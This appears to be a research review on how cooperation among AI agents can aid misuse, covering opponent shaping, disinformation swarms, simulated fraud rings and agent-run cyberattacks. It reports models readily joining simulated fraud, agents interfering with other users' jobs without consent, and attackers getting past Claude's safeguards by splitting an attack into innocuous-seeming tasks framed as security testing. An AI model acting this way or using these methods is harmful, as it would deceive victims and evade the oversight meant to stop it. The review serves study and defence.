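Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) reviews evidence that it supports cooperation among people. Children, for example, become more cooperative as it develops. An AI assistant with this ability might help people write a document together by suggesting that one of them soften a comment. But Street also cites studies of bullying that found ringleaders had a better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and those who defended the victims.

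Reasoning about minds can have several levels. "I think you believe that she knows" has three. Street reports that simulated agents scored higher in a negotiation game with each additional level, up to five, which is about the limit for most people. An agent that reasons this way could negotiate a good price for its user, but a scammer could use it to manipulate victims. To impersonate a chief executive, for instance, a criminal's agent has to judge what a finance clerk believes the executive wants and what the clerk would find suspicious.

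*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also calls theory of mind "dual-use", because manipulation and deception often require it. It also helps an AI system understand people's goals and may enable AI agents to cooperate with one another against people. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) found that models could match people on particular tests but that their theory of mind was still limited and unreliable. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this limit may now offer potential victims little protection.

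### Sanctioning

Sanctioning means punishing others for what they do, in order to change their behaviour. Social norms depend on it. Suppose someone can gain *g* by breaking a rule, gets caught with probability *q* and then loses *f*. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

*q* × *f* > *g*

If cheating brings in 10 and half of all cheats get caught, the penalty must be more than 20 to deter cheating. The same condition applies to a fisher who exceeds a quota and a gang member who keeps part of the loot. AI agents that watch a shared account could make cheats more likely to get caught in both cases.

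In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models sustain peace when cheating is tempting. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers fight over territories called supply centres, and one player wins. The researchers changed the scoring so that each country earns points every year for the supply centres it holds, minus its military units. Disarming therefore raises a country's score but invites attack. They proved that, in a simplified version of the game, players can do better by disarming earlier. But early disarmament gives a cheat time to rebuild an army and seize undefended territory, so the other players must be able to retaliate together.

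In experiments by Mukobi and colleagues, GPT-4 agents often disarmed and did well when everyone played peacefully. But a single player could exploit them by waiting until the others had few units and then attacking. The agents kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attacks had begun. Mukobi and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't punish cheats well enough to sustain cooperation. Current models are much stronger and may do better. An agent that has learned to punish cheats could help enforce a disarmament treaty or a price-fixing agreement.

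### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means acting in ways that change what another agent learns to do. It takes advantage of how a simple learning agent repeats actions that were rewarded and treats the other players as a fixed part of its surroundings.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models to play simple games against each other. One model in each pair, the learner, updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so its training rewarded it for the effect of its moves on the learner over the whole series. Its input also included a running count of past outcomes.

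Two ordinary learners playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the petrol stations' game, ended up defecting against each other. A shaper playing an ordinary learner could instead steer it into behaviour that the shaper could exploit. Shapers could also do this in Chicken and in Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But the same method improved the joint result in Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone.

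Exploitation of this kind also appeared in earlier research. The method in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) learned an extortion strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategy's victim earns the most by cooperating, but the extortionist takes the larger share of the gains. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained against simple learners also extorted them into "unfair cooperation".

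An operator would need a target that keeps learning to use shaping in a crime. A shop's pricing program or a fraud filter might be such a target if it regularly retrains on new data. A fraudster could feed a filter harmless payments of an unusual kind until it stopped flagging them. The experiments used small games with two choices per player, so they are only weak evidence that such an attack would work.

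### How researchers assess their own methods

Many papers on cooperation include a statement about possible social effects, and these statements differ widely. *You Only Align Once* (2026) presents a method for spreading cooperative behaviour through a network from a few "seed" agents. Its ethics statement notes that malicious actors could in theory use the same technique to spread harmful or deceptive behaviour. *CooT* (2025) presents a method that helps agents adapt to unfamiliar teammates. According to its impact statement, the experiments should cause no immediate harm, but similar methods could help agents "exploit predictable partners".

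Barbi and colleagues, who studied how to stop one confused agent from ruining a team's work, point out that strong teams of agents might solve tasks that current AI can't, which is a risk if the user is malicious. Mukobi and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems cooperative skills without also enabling them to collude against their human overseers.

Other statements express less concern. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) acknowledges that shaping has good and bad uses, but considers immediate harm unlikely and argues that studying shaping will help prevent misuse. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (2025) answers a checklist question about harm by stating that the work is mainly theoretical and has "no immediate societal impacts".

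These statements show that concern about misuse is common among the people who develop the methods. These people know the methods well but may have thought about misuse for only a few minutes. None of the statements describes an actual case of misuse.

### The argument that this research enables misuse

The concern about misuse can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Skill at coordination and cooperation serves harmful goals as well as good ones.
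2. Research improves this skill.
3. Malicious operators can obtain the improvements.
4. When they do, people outside the group are worse off.

If all four are true, research on cooperation does some harm, though its benefits could still be greater.

There is good evidence that the skill carries over to harmful goals. The opponent-shaping experiments used the same method both to exploit and to help, and *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) simulated groups of malicious agents that spread misinformation and operated in online markets. Barbi and colleagues came across something similar by accident. In their detective game, agents often struggled when the instructions contained the words "accuse", "suspect" and "culprit", perhaps because safety training had made them reluctant to accuse anyone. The researchers replaced these words with "award", "character" and "winner" without changing the task.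 If they were right about the cause, the reluctance depended on the wording, and the agents already had the necessary skill.

Some tools do favour cooperation over coercion. The deposit in the table works for threats because A can set it up alone. If it also needed B's signature, B would still sign to support the promise, since B gains from the trade, but would never sign to make a threat against itself credible. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments that several parties must agree to may favour cooperation for this kind of reason. The law already makes a similar distinction. Clifton notes that it lets people sign binding contracts but typically doesn't let them ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat.

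Requiring signatures protects only the people who have to sign. The members of a price-fixing ring would all sign an agreement to keep prices high, and their customers would have no say in it.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that skill at "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, may favour cooperation, because listeners can ignore messages that don't help them. But this protects only listeners who can recognise unhelpful messages, and fraud victims often can't. The first premise is therefore true of many cooperative skills. Researchers can still design some tools to be much more useful for mutual benefit than for coercion, but preventing harm to outsiders is harder.

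Malicious operators can easily get many of the methods for improving cooperation among AI agents. Lu and colleagues published their code. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a freely available model with about two billion parameters on a single graphics processor. In one version of Barbi and colleagues' detective game, two open-weight models did about as well as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, once the monitoring program could restart the game twice. Some improvements require no code, only a few sentences of instructions that anyone can copy.

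A published method may still be of little use to a criminal. Turning a result about a two-choice game into a working fraud takes skill and testing. The most capable models run on their developers' computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. A swarm of thousands of agents is also expensive to run. The third premise is therefore strongest for simple techniques that work with open-weight models and for coordination features already built into commercial products, and weaker for methods that need the most capable models or a lot of computing power.

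### Do agents with one operator need this research?

Much of the research on commitment and sanctioning deals with agents whose interests conflict. An operator who gives every agent the same goal can avoid much of that conflict, so research on mixed-motive games may be of little help to a single criminal running a team of agents.

Recent experiments support this objection. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one test, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Someone who controls all the agents can avoid this loss by putting one agent in charge of the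 budget.

Simple changes also helped the separate agents. The researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which improved results for teams of every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. In another test, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. Adding three instructions, including a rule against offering patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Neither the lead agent nor the added instructions involved commitment devices or punishment.

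Research on common-interest games is dual-use because better ways to divide up work, share findings and catch errors are useful to any operator, including a criminal one. Research on conflicting interests could also be misused, even if a criminal's agents all work towards the same goal, because the criminal's interests conflict with the victim's. Credible threats, theory of mind and opponent shaping could all help a team, or even a single agent, to exploit the people it targets.

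Separate criminals who form an alliance, by contrast, do have mixed motives. Suppose one gang writes ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and another breaks into companies and installs it. The gang that collects the ransom might keep all of it, and the gang that writes the software might secretly sell access to the same victims. If each gang runs its own agents, those agents serve different operators. A program that automatically divided each ransom could help the gangs trust each other, as could a record of which partners had cheated before. Allied states whose agents plan an operation together could face similar problems, since each may want to hold back information or leave the riskiest work to the others.

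*Worse Together* suggests how much such an alliance might lose without better cooperation. In its shared-budget test, agents running OpenAI's and Qwen's models stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A gang would probably not stay long with a partner whose agents kept interfering with its work. But the users in these experiments had no reason to fear each other, so the results may understate the difficulty an alliance would face. Adding a lead agent is also harder for an alliance than for a single operator, because the members have to agree on who controls the agent. Research on trusted mediators and binding agreements could help them with this problem.

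AI agents that help criminals cooperate would weaken a protection the public has now. Mistrust makes some criminal partnerships too risky to start, and it leads others to break up or gives their members a reason to inform on one another. The protection is only partial, since criminals already use ratings, threats and personal ties to keep partners honest. AI agents could also let them make deals with strangers that these older methods are too slow or unreliable to support.

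## Agent teams in influence campaigns and fraud

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what people think, often through fake accounts. Like fraud, it depends on winning trust, and a group can win trust in ways that one account can't. For example, ten strangers who praise the same investment are more convincing than one, and AI agents could play all ten. Most of the evidence on how well agents would do this comes from simulations in which language models also play the victims.

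### The argument about malicious swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams of AI agents could manipulate public opinion far more effectively than older networks of fake accounts. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, and *Science* published it in January 2026.

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human operators to run fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The operation also aimed to spread distrust, so Schroeder and colleagues don't call it a complete failure. They treat it as an example of the limits of human operators, who cost money, work slowly and can test only a few messages. Simple bots are cheaper, but they repeat the same text on a fixed schedule,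 which makes them easier to detect.

A malicious swarm, as Schroeder and colleagues define it, would not have these limits. Its agents keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared aim in different styles, adapt as reactions come in, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "swarm".

Schroeder and colleagues expect such a swarm to improve on older networks in five ways. One operator could run thousands of personas that adjust to local events and periodically synchronise with a central node. The agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and adapt to the beliefs and slang of each. They could evade detectors that look for accounts behaving too similarly to be independent. They could test many versions of a message and pass the best on to the rest of the swarm. They could also stay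 in a community for a long time and gradually shift its conversation.

Only some of these advantages come from coordination. A single agent can keep a believable identity for months, and separate copies with different instructions can write in different styles without coordinating. But agents do need to coordinate, or have a program coordinate them, to share test results and divide communities among themselves.

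### How apparent agreement could change beliefs

Schroeder and colleagues put the most stress on "synthetic consensus", which Schroeder describes in UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026) as "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale". Agents join communities that normally disagree with each other. They introduce the same claim in each one, in a style that suits its members, and like one another's posts. Members then conclude that people on all sides accept the claim. Many adopt it, because people take their opinions from peers more than from evidence, and some pass it on to people the agents never contacted.

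A simple calculation shows why it matters that readers don't know about the coordination. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that people who post about such claims are right 60% of the time. Each independent post in favour should then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After ten such posts and none against, the odds are

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

and the reader is 98% confident. If one operator wrote all ten posts and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, they contain no information, and the reader should still be at 50%.

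Real readers don't calculate like this, and many ignore strangers. But the example shows that even a careful reader can be badly misled by treating the posts as independent. The agents don't have to communicate to cause this error. Ten separate copies, each told to promote the claim under a different name, would mislead this reader just as much. Coordination can make the deception harder to spot, for example by stopping the copies from contradicting each other or from all joining the same discussion.

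Schroeder and colleagues describe other harms. A swarm could drive journalists or politicians out of public life with abuse that seems to come from thousands of unconnected people. It could also fill the web with text meant to end up in the training data of future language models. The researchers suspect that the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already does this, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Some operators could even benefit from being exposed, since people who learn about fake accounts may start to distrust real ones.

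The article presents all these harms as conditional. They depend partly on whether platforms reward engagement regardless of who produces it, and people may protect themselves by moving to smaller groups or relying on trusted news outlets. The article also proposes defences, such as monitoring for coordinated accounts and better ways to prove that a user is a real person.

### Evidence from actual campaigns

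The evidence that swarms would persuade people is indirect. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory research in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs, but this involved conversations with a single model, so it doesn't show that a hidden group of models would be more persuasive. The 2016 campaign doesn't show what a swarm could do either, because it barely reached most users.

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, applied the argument to Africa. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale anywhere. To describe what does exist, they distinguish four levels:

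1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of AI personas with different identities.
3. Agents jointly adapt their messages and targets, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

The cases they report seem to belong mostly to the lower levels. One report identified a network on X that used AI to support Rwanda's government. In Ethiopia, AI-generated images, videos, voices and songs have promoted the country's ambition to gain access to the Red Sea, and former officials have shared some of them. In another state-backed campaign, the operators produced more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but it doesn't show that the articles changed anyone's mind or that agents coordinated.

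Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. People would supply local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust, while models would translate and produce content in volume. Ethiopia's government already has many of the people it would need, including a "media army", paid activists and influencers, and supporters abroad. Mali is more fragmented, with the state, armed groups and foreign powers competing to explain the same conflict. Swarms could therefore strengthen the government's control of information in Ethiopia and add to the confusion in Mali.

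Limited internet access reduces the direct reach of such campaigns. In 2025, an estimated 36% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common source of news in the 38 countries surveyed. But many journalists, officials and teachers are online. If they mistake a swarm's posts for public opinion and repeat its claims on the radio, listeners can't inspect the accounts behind them. Models also perform worse in many African languages, which makes fake personas less convincing but weakens automated moderation. These effects are forecasts that nobody has tested in the field.

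### What coordination adds to a simulated campaign

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of coordination more directly. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 simulated users, half of whom already leaned towards the campaign's views. In the first setting, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates. In the third, they reviewed their results every five steps and proposed tactics, which a separate agent turned into a ranked list for the group.

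| | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post** | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| **Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post** | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| **Average size of a cascade** | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| **Diversity of the audience, from 0 to 1** | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

A cascade is a post and all the re-shares and comments that follow. Cascades seem to include contributions from teammates, so re-shares by ordinary users are a better measure of success. Those re-shares rose by 36% when the agents knew their teammates and by 59% when they planned jointly. More than half of the larger gain thus came from giving agents a list of their teammates' account names, which takes an operator almost no effort. Agents with this list often re-shared a post because teammates had already supported it.

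The goal and the number of agents stayed the same, so the gain didn't come from adding agents. But joint planning also gave the agents detailed performance data and more computing time, which may explain part of its advantage. The test had only three runs per setting. Coordination also didn't bring in a more diverse audience, and a user who shares a hashtag doesn't necessarily agree with it.

### A simulated misinformation network

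*When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, a July 2025 study led by Ren, used a much larger group, with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones on a simulated social network. Most experiments ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On average, each agent had a 2% chance of acting at any step, so the malicious accounts didn't stand out by being unusually active. They spread false claims about subjects such as Covid-19, taken from a collection of real news stories and posts. In a second scenario, malicious buyers and sellers on a shopping site used fake reviews and purchases to promote bad products.

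The researchers compared two kinds of malicious group. In one, a leader reviewed the group's progress, such as which false claims were getting little attention, and told the active members what to do. The other had no leader, and agents could see which posts came from teammates and decide for themselves whether to support them. To measure harm, the researchers counted only what ordinary agents did, such as liking or re-sharing the group's posts or buying its products.

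Leaderless groups did more harm in both scenarios. The researchers explain that these agents behaved in more varied ways and explored the platform more thoroughly, while agents under a leader became too similar. Another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, showed the same pattern in the misinformation scenario. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a lead agent made teams worse at open-ended searches.

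The comparison doesn't show what happens without coordination, though, because both groups were coordinated. In one place the paper describes the leaderless agents as acting independently, but in another it describes them as observing and imitating each other. Their instructions included the number of partners they had, the group's progress and lessons that teammates had drawn from earlier actions. The researchers came closer to measuring the effect of coordination in a further test that stopped agents from seeing their teammates' lessons. Without those lessons, the group did less harm and adapted less well.

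Another weakness is that the leader was a small model, with seven billion parameters. It may have given poor orders, and a stronger leader might reverse the result. The victims were also language models, which may be much easier or harder to deceive than people.

The researchers also varied the size of leaderless groups from 1 to 100 agents while keeping the number of initial posts the same. Likes, comments and re-shares all rose with group size, but each additional agent added less once the group was fairly large. Many rarely active accounts did better than one very active account. Coordination may have little to do with this advantage. The platform favoured posts from accounts that a user follows, so spreading the same activity over more accounts could reach more people even if the agents ignored each other.

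The effect of a single malicious agent is unclear. According to the paper's introduction, adding one agent reduced misinformation, and a sharp change came once there were more than ten. The results section describes a steady rise from 1 to 100 agents, with no sharp change. Misinformation could have dropped with the first agent and risen steadily after that, but the reported comparison starts at one agent. The claim that a group suddenly becomes dangerous above a certain size therefore has weak support.

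### A simulated fraud ring

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) extended this work to financial fraud. They had a language model write 2,800 bait posts covering 28 types of scam, including fake investments, lottery prizes and romances. The main experiments put 10 fraudsters among 100 ordinary users. Fraudsters could attract attention with public posts, build trust in private messages and then ask for money. They could also message each other privately to share information about targets and agree on a plan.

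The study measured the share of all ordinary users who lost money and the share of private conversations between fraudsters and users that ended in fraud. The ordinary users all ran on Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives results for some of the models used as fraudsters.

| Fraudsters' model | Users defrauded | Conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 41% | 60.2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning** | 17% | 76.5% |
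| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 17% | 64.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 11% | 45.8% |
| **o4-mini** | 6% | 44.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 4% | 11.1% |

More capable models tended to defraud more users, with exceptions such as o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive in private, but DeepSeek-R1 reached far more people. Its agents kept their posts visible by writing 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o. In one case, a lead fraudster told accomplices to pose as relatives or officials to make a story more believable.

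Almost none of the models refused to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused in only 0.3% of cases, although its instructions openly stated the fraudulent aim. Llama 3.1-405B was the exception and often took no action. These refusal rates may not be typical of the much newer models released since.

The results depend heavily on which model plays the victims. When DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters, they defrauded 11% of users running on Qwen2.5-32B, 4% of those on the larger Qwen2.5-72B and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3 itself. These figures do not predict how many people would fall for the same scams.

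### Coordination or a better model?

Ren and colleagues also counted how many fraudsters contacted each user in private. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, 41% of users heard from at least two of them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers take this as a sign that the DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded more.

The figures don't isolate the effect of coordination, because the two groups ran on different models and contacted different numbers of people. The paper describes the 41% as a share of the victims contacted, but its table also includes users whom nobody contacted, who made up 25% of users with DeepSeek-R1 and 84% with DeepSeek-V3. Among users with at least one contact, the shares approached by two or more fraudsters were much closer, at 55% with DeepSeek-R1 and 38% with DeepSeek-V3.

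Some of this overlap would happen by chance. Suppose each of the ten fraudsters picks targets independently and contacts any given user with probability *q*. The chance that nobody contacts a user is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, and the chance that exactly one fraudster does is 10*q*(1 − *q*)⁹. For DeepSeek-R1, the first probability must equal 25%, so *q* is about 13%. The table compares the observed shares of users with those expected by chance.

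| Fraudsters who contacted a user | DeepSeek-R1, observed | DeepSeek-R1, by chance | DeepSeek-V3, observed | DeepSeek-V3, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 25% | 25% | 84% | 84% |
| **One** | 34% | 37% | 10% | 15% |
| **Two or more** | 41% | 38% | 6% | 1% |
| **Four or more** | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

With DeepSeek-R1, the share of users approached by at least two fraudsters was about what ten independent fraudsters would produce. More users than expected heard from four or more. The agents may have worked together to target these users, or several may have separately noticed the same promising targets, so it is hard to tell from the overlap how much the agents colluded.

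A different experiment in the same study gives much better evidence. Ren and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 for the fraudsters throughout and changed only whether they could privately share information and plan together. The fraudsters defrauded 41% of users with this private channel and 17% without it, and the share of conversations that ended in fraud fell from 60.2% to 35.0% when the channel was removed. In this simulation, coordination accounted for 24 of the 41 victims per 100 users, and separate copies of the same agent could have defrauded the other 17.

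This comparison is a close but inexact measure of how much harm coordination adds. The private messages gave the team extra text to work with and probably used more computing, so the two conditions didn't have the same budget. Fraudsters without the channel still had a common goal and may have recognised each other's posts, in which case the 17% already includes some coordination. The paper also gives only one figure for each condition and doesn't show how much it varies between runs. DeepSeek-V3's result ranges from 11% to 15% across comparable tests, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 24 points is probably not just noise.

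The choice of model also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 without the private channel defrauded more users than DeepSeek-V3 did with it. Ren and colleagues don't report a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with and without the channel, so it isn't known whether weaker agents gain as much from coordination. They may gain less, since a private channel helps only agents that can make and follow a useful plan.

DeepSeek-R1's success rate also rose when conversations could run longer, from 10.8% with a limit of five rounds to 60.2% with a limit of 40. A single agent can therefore do much of what makes these scams work by keeping a conversation going.

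### Warnings, advance education and bans

Both of Ren's studies tested ways to protect users. In the misinformation study, the researchers educated ordinary agents in advance by telling them to check who was sharing a claim and to watch for tricks such as emotional headlines. They warned agents by labelling every malicious post halfway through the simulation. To ban accounts, they had GPT-4 review them at regular intervals and remove those it classified as malicious.

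Warnings worked best, followed by bans and then advance education. But the researchers gave warnings an unrealistic advantage by identifying malicious posts without error. The warnings also included advice not to like, share or comment on the post. The simulated users were language models, which are trained to follow instructions, so they may have followed this advice more readily than people would.

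The malicious agents adapted to both measures. After the warnings appeared, they wrote many more new posts and chose their words more carefully. After bans, the remaining agents imitated ordinary users, and the detector's accuracy fell from about 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. The researchers partly scripted this adaptation by showing the remaining agents what the banned accounts had done and telling them to avoid similar behaviour.

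Accuracy is also a misleading measure here. Only 100 of the 1,000 accounts were malicious at the start, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have been right 90% of the time. If the reported figures cover all accounts, 91.3% is barely better than that. Recall, the share of malicious accounts that the detector catches, is more informative, and it also fell as the agents adapted.

In the fraud study, bans worked better than warnings. The table shows the share of users that DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded and the share of conversations that ended in fraud.

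| Measure | Users defrauded | Conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15% | 45.8% |
| **Warnings on posts and in private chats** | 10% | 50.0% |
| **Bans** | 3% | 6.7% |
| **Shared alerts from all ordinary users** | 2% | 12.5% |

The rise from 45.8% to 50.0% under warnings rests on too few conversations to show that the fraudsters adapted, though Ren and colleagues see it as a dangerous sign that they did. Their contact counts for DeepSeek-V3 imply about 24 private conversations, so the rise amounts to roughly one more success. Warnings may also have scared off the most cautious users before a conversation began, leaving a more gullible group. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate fell under warnings, from 52.9% to 46.2%.

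For the bans, another agent read each account's public activity and gave it a risk score. It caught about three quarters of the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters without removing any ordinary users. One fraudster it missed posted mainly about art and charity and only occasionally asked for money. In a harder test, fraudsters learned from each round of bans, and the share it caught dropped from about 90% to 75%, still without false alarms. Real platforms have far more honest users than fraudsters, so even a very low rate of false alarms could affect many people.

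To help potential victims coordinate, Ren and colleagues told ordinary agents to post warnings and message others when they noticed a scam or fell for one. These shared alerts worked almost as well when only half of the agents took part. Real victims may be less willing to speak up because admitting they lost money can be embarrassing.

### Newer models and larger groups

No one seems to have published a direct replication of either of Ren's studies with the stronger models of 2026. Two simulations from that year examine related questions with newer methods and larger groups.

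Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, used Gemma 4 31B, a newer open-weight model, to simulate influence campaigns with 1,000 campaign agents and 10,000 ordinary users. A manager agent gave the campaign agents private guidance. Each user had a score from 0 to 10 for opinions such as trust in public institutions. Whenever a user saw a relevant post, the simulator changed the score by

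Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

where *p* is how persuasive a judging model found the post, *τ* is the user's trust in its source, *u* is how easily that user changes, *r* is a discount for repetition, *λ* is a rate of change for the topic, *d* is the direction in which the post pushes, and *γ* is the judging model's confidence.

Average trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points compared with identical societies that had no campaign. A separate campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. All three shifts were statistically significant over 13 pairs of runs, but their size depends on the formula. Olejnik and colleagues set *λ* and the other rules in advance, and a language model judged the posts, so they don't present the results as estimates of real persuasion. The comparison was also with no campaign, so it isn't evidence of whether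 1,000 agents with a manager do better than 1,000 without one.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how many harmful agents it takes to disrupt a society of a given size. The agents exchanged messages and traded in a shared market for 30 simulated days, while the harmful ones ran a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at a high price. A society collapsed if the harmful messages spread widely and, at the same time, either the price moved sharply away from normal or trading became very difficult.

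In a society of 100 agents, the risk of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of the agents were harmful. In a society of 2,000, it took only 2.2%. The number of harmful agents needed still rose, from about 5 to 44. Zhang and colleagues summarise the pattern with the formula

*α* ∝ *N*^(−0.222)

where *α* is the critical share of harmful agents and *N* is the size of the society. The critical number, *α* × *N*, grows roughly as *N*^0.778, so doubling the society raises it by about 71%. The trend was similar with five other language models.

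A harmful group of fixed size did less damage as the society grew. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues kept the number of fraudsters at ten and added ordinary users, the share of users defrauded fell from 12% of 100 to 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500. An operator on a large platform would therefore need more agents or a wider reach to do the same damage. In Zhang and colleagues' market, letting messages reach more agents lowered the share of harmful agents needed to cause a collapse, but making agents more inclined to follow others had little effect.

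## Agent teams in cyberattacks

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on hacking tasks. A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know about. The researchers used GPT-4 agents and tested them on 15 real flaws in web software that became public after the model's training data ended. They didn't describe the flaws to the agents. In the team, a planning agent explored each website and a manager agent chose which specialist agents to use. Within five attempts, the team exploited 8 of the 15 flaws and a single agent exploited 3.

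Giving a single agent five attempts is like running five separate copies and keeping any success, so parallel copies alone don't explain the team's lead. But one attempt by the team could involve several agents and more computing. The specialist agents also had reference documents about their type of flaw, and the team did worse without them. A single agent given a description of each flaw succeeded about 1.4 times as often as the team, so knowing where the weakness was helped more in this test than having teammates.

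GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the same gap is unlikely today. A single agent running a current model can probably exploit many of these flaws, and Kim and colleagues found that teams rarely help when one agent can do the task alone. But real attackers have begun to use similar designs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes how the more advanced attackers are moving from simply prompting a model to using workflows run by agents. Several of the tools they use are free to download.

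### Groups of Claude instances

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how, in September 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic is highly confident that the attackers worked for the Chinese state.

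The attackers ran Claude instances in groups, with some directing the work and others carrying it out. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At the busiest times, the instances made several requests per second. The attackers had to check the results because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail for others to verify the account.

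A person couldn't make several requests per second, but separate copies of Claude could have worked just as fast without coordinating. Coordination may have mattered more for getting Claude to take part. According to Anthropic, the attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation and presented it as legitimate security testing. But a person or an ordinary program can also divide work this way, so the agents may not have needed to communicate with each other. Developers could test this by giving one instance a complete simulated attack and dividing the same attack among several instances that can communicate, then comparing how often they refuse and how often the attack succeeds. Giving the same parts to a third group that can't communicate would show whether communication adds anything.

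### One agent and a person working by hand

In a 2026 case studied by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a Chinese-speaking operator worked without an agent team. The operator ran the Chinese model DeepSeek through a program called Hermes Agent. The agent looked for targets, chose among publicly known flaws, downloaded attack code that others had written and tried it out. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator beyond the initial task in a session from May 2026.

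When the agent had no success with its first choice of software, it compared ten other types and picked a more promising one. It found 25,209 systems in China that ran this software, sampled about 100 and identified three with a vulnerable version. Unit 42 estimates that this took minutes and would have taken a person hundreds of hours. But the agent didn't fully compromise any target, because the systems it reached lacked the settings the attacks required.

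The operator also attacked systems by hand with conventional tools. All the confirmed damage came from these manual attacks, in which the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. Across both methods, the operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The real figures may be higher, because the operator had deleted one list of targets before Unit 42 saw the files.

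Unit 42 describes only one agent at work, so the case gives a rough picture of an attack without agent coordination, but it doesn't show that a team would have done better. The agent failed on all 100 systems it tried, out of a list of 25,209. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so if the sample was representative, as many as 750 of the listed systems might have been open to the same attack. Separate copies of the agent could have tried the rest of the list without communicating. Researchers would have to test agents on the same targets, with and without shared findings, to learn whether a team could have done more.

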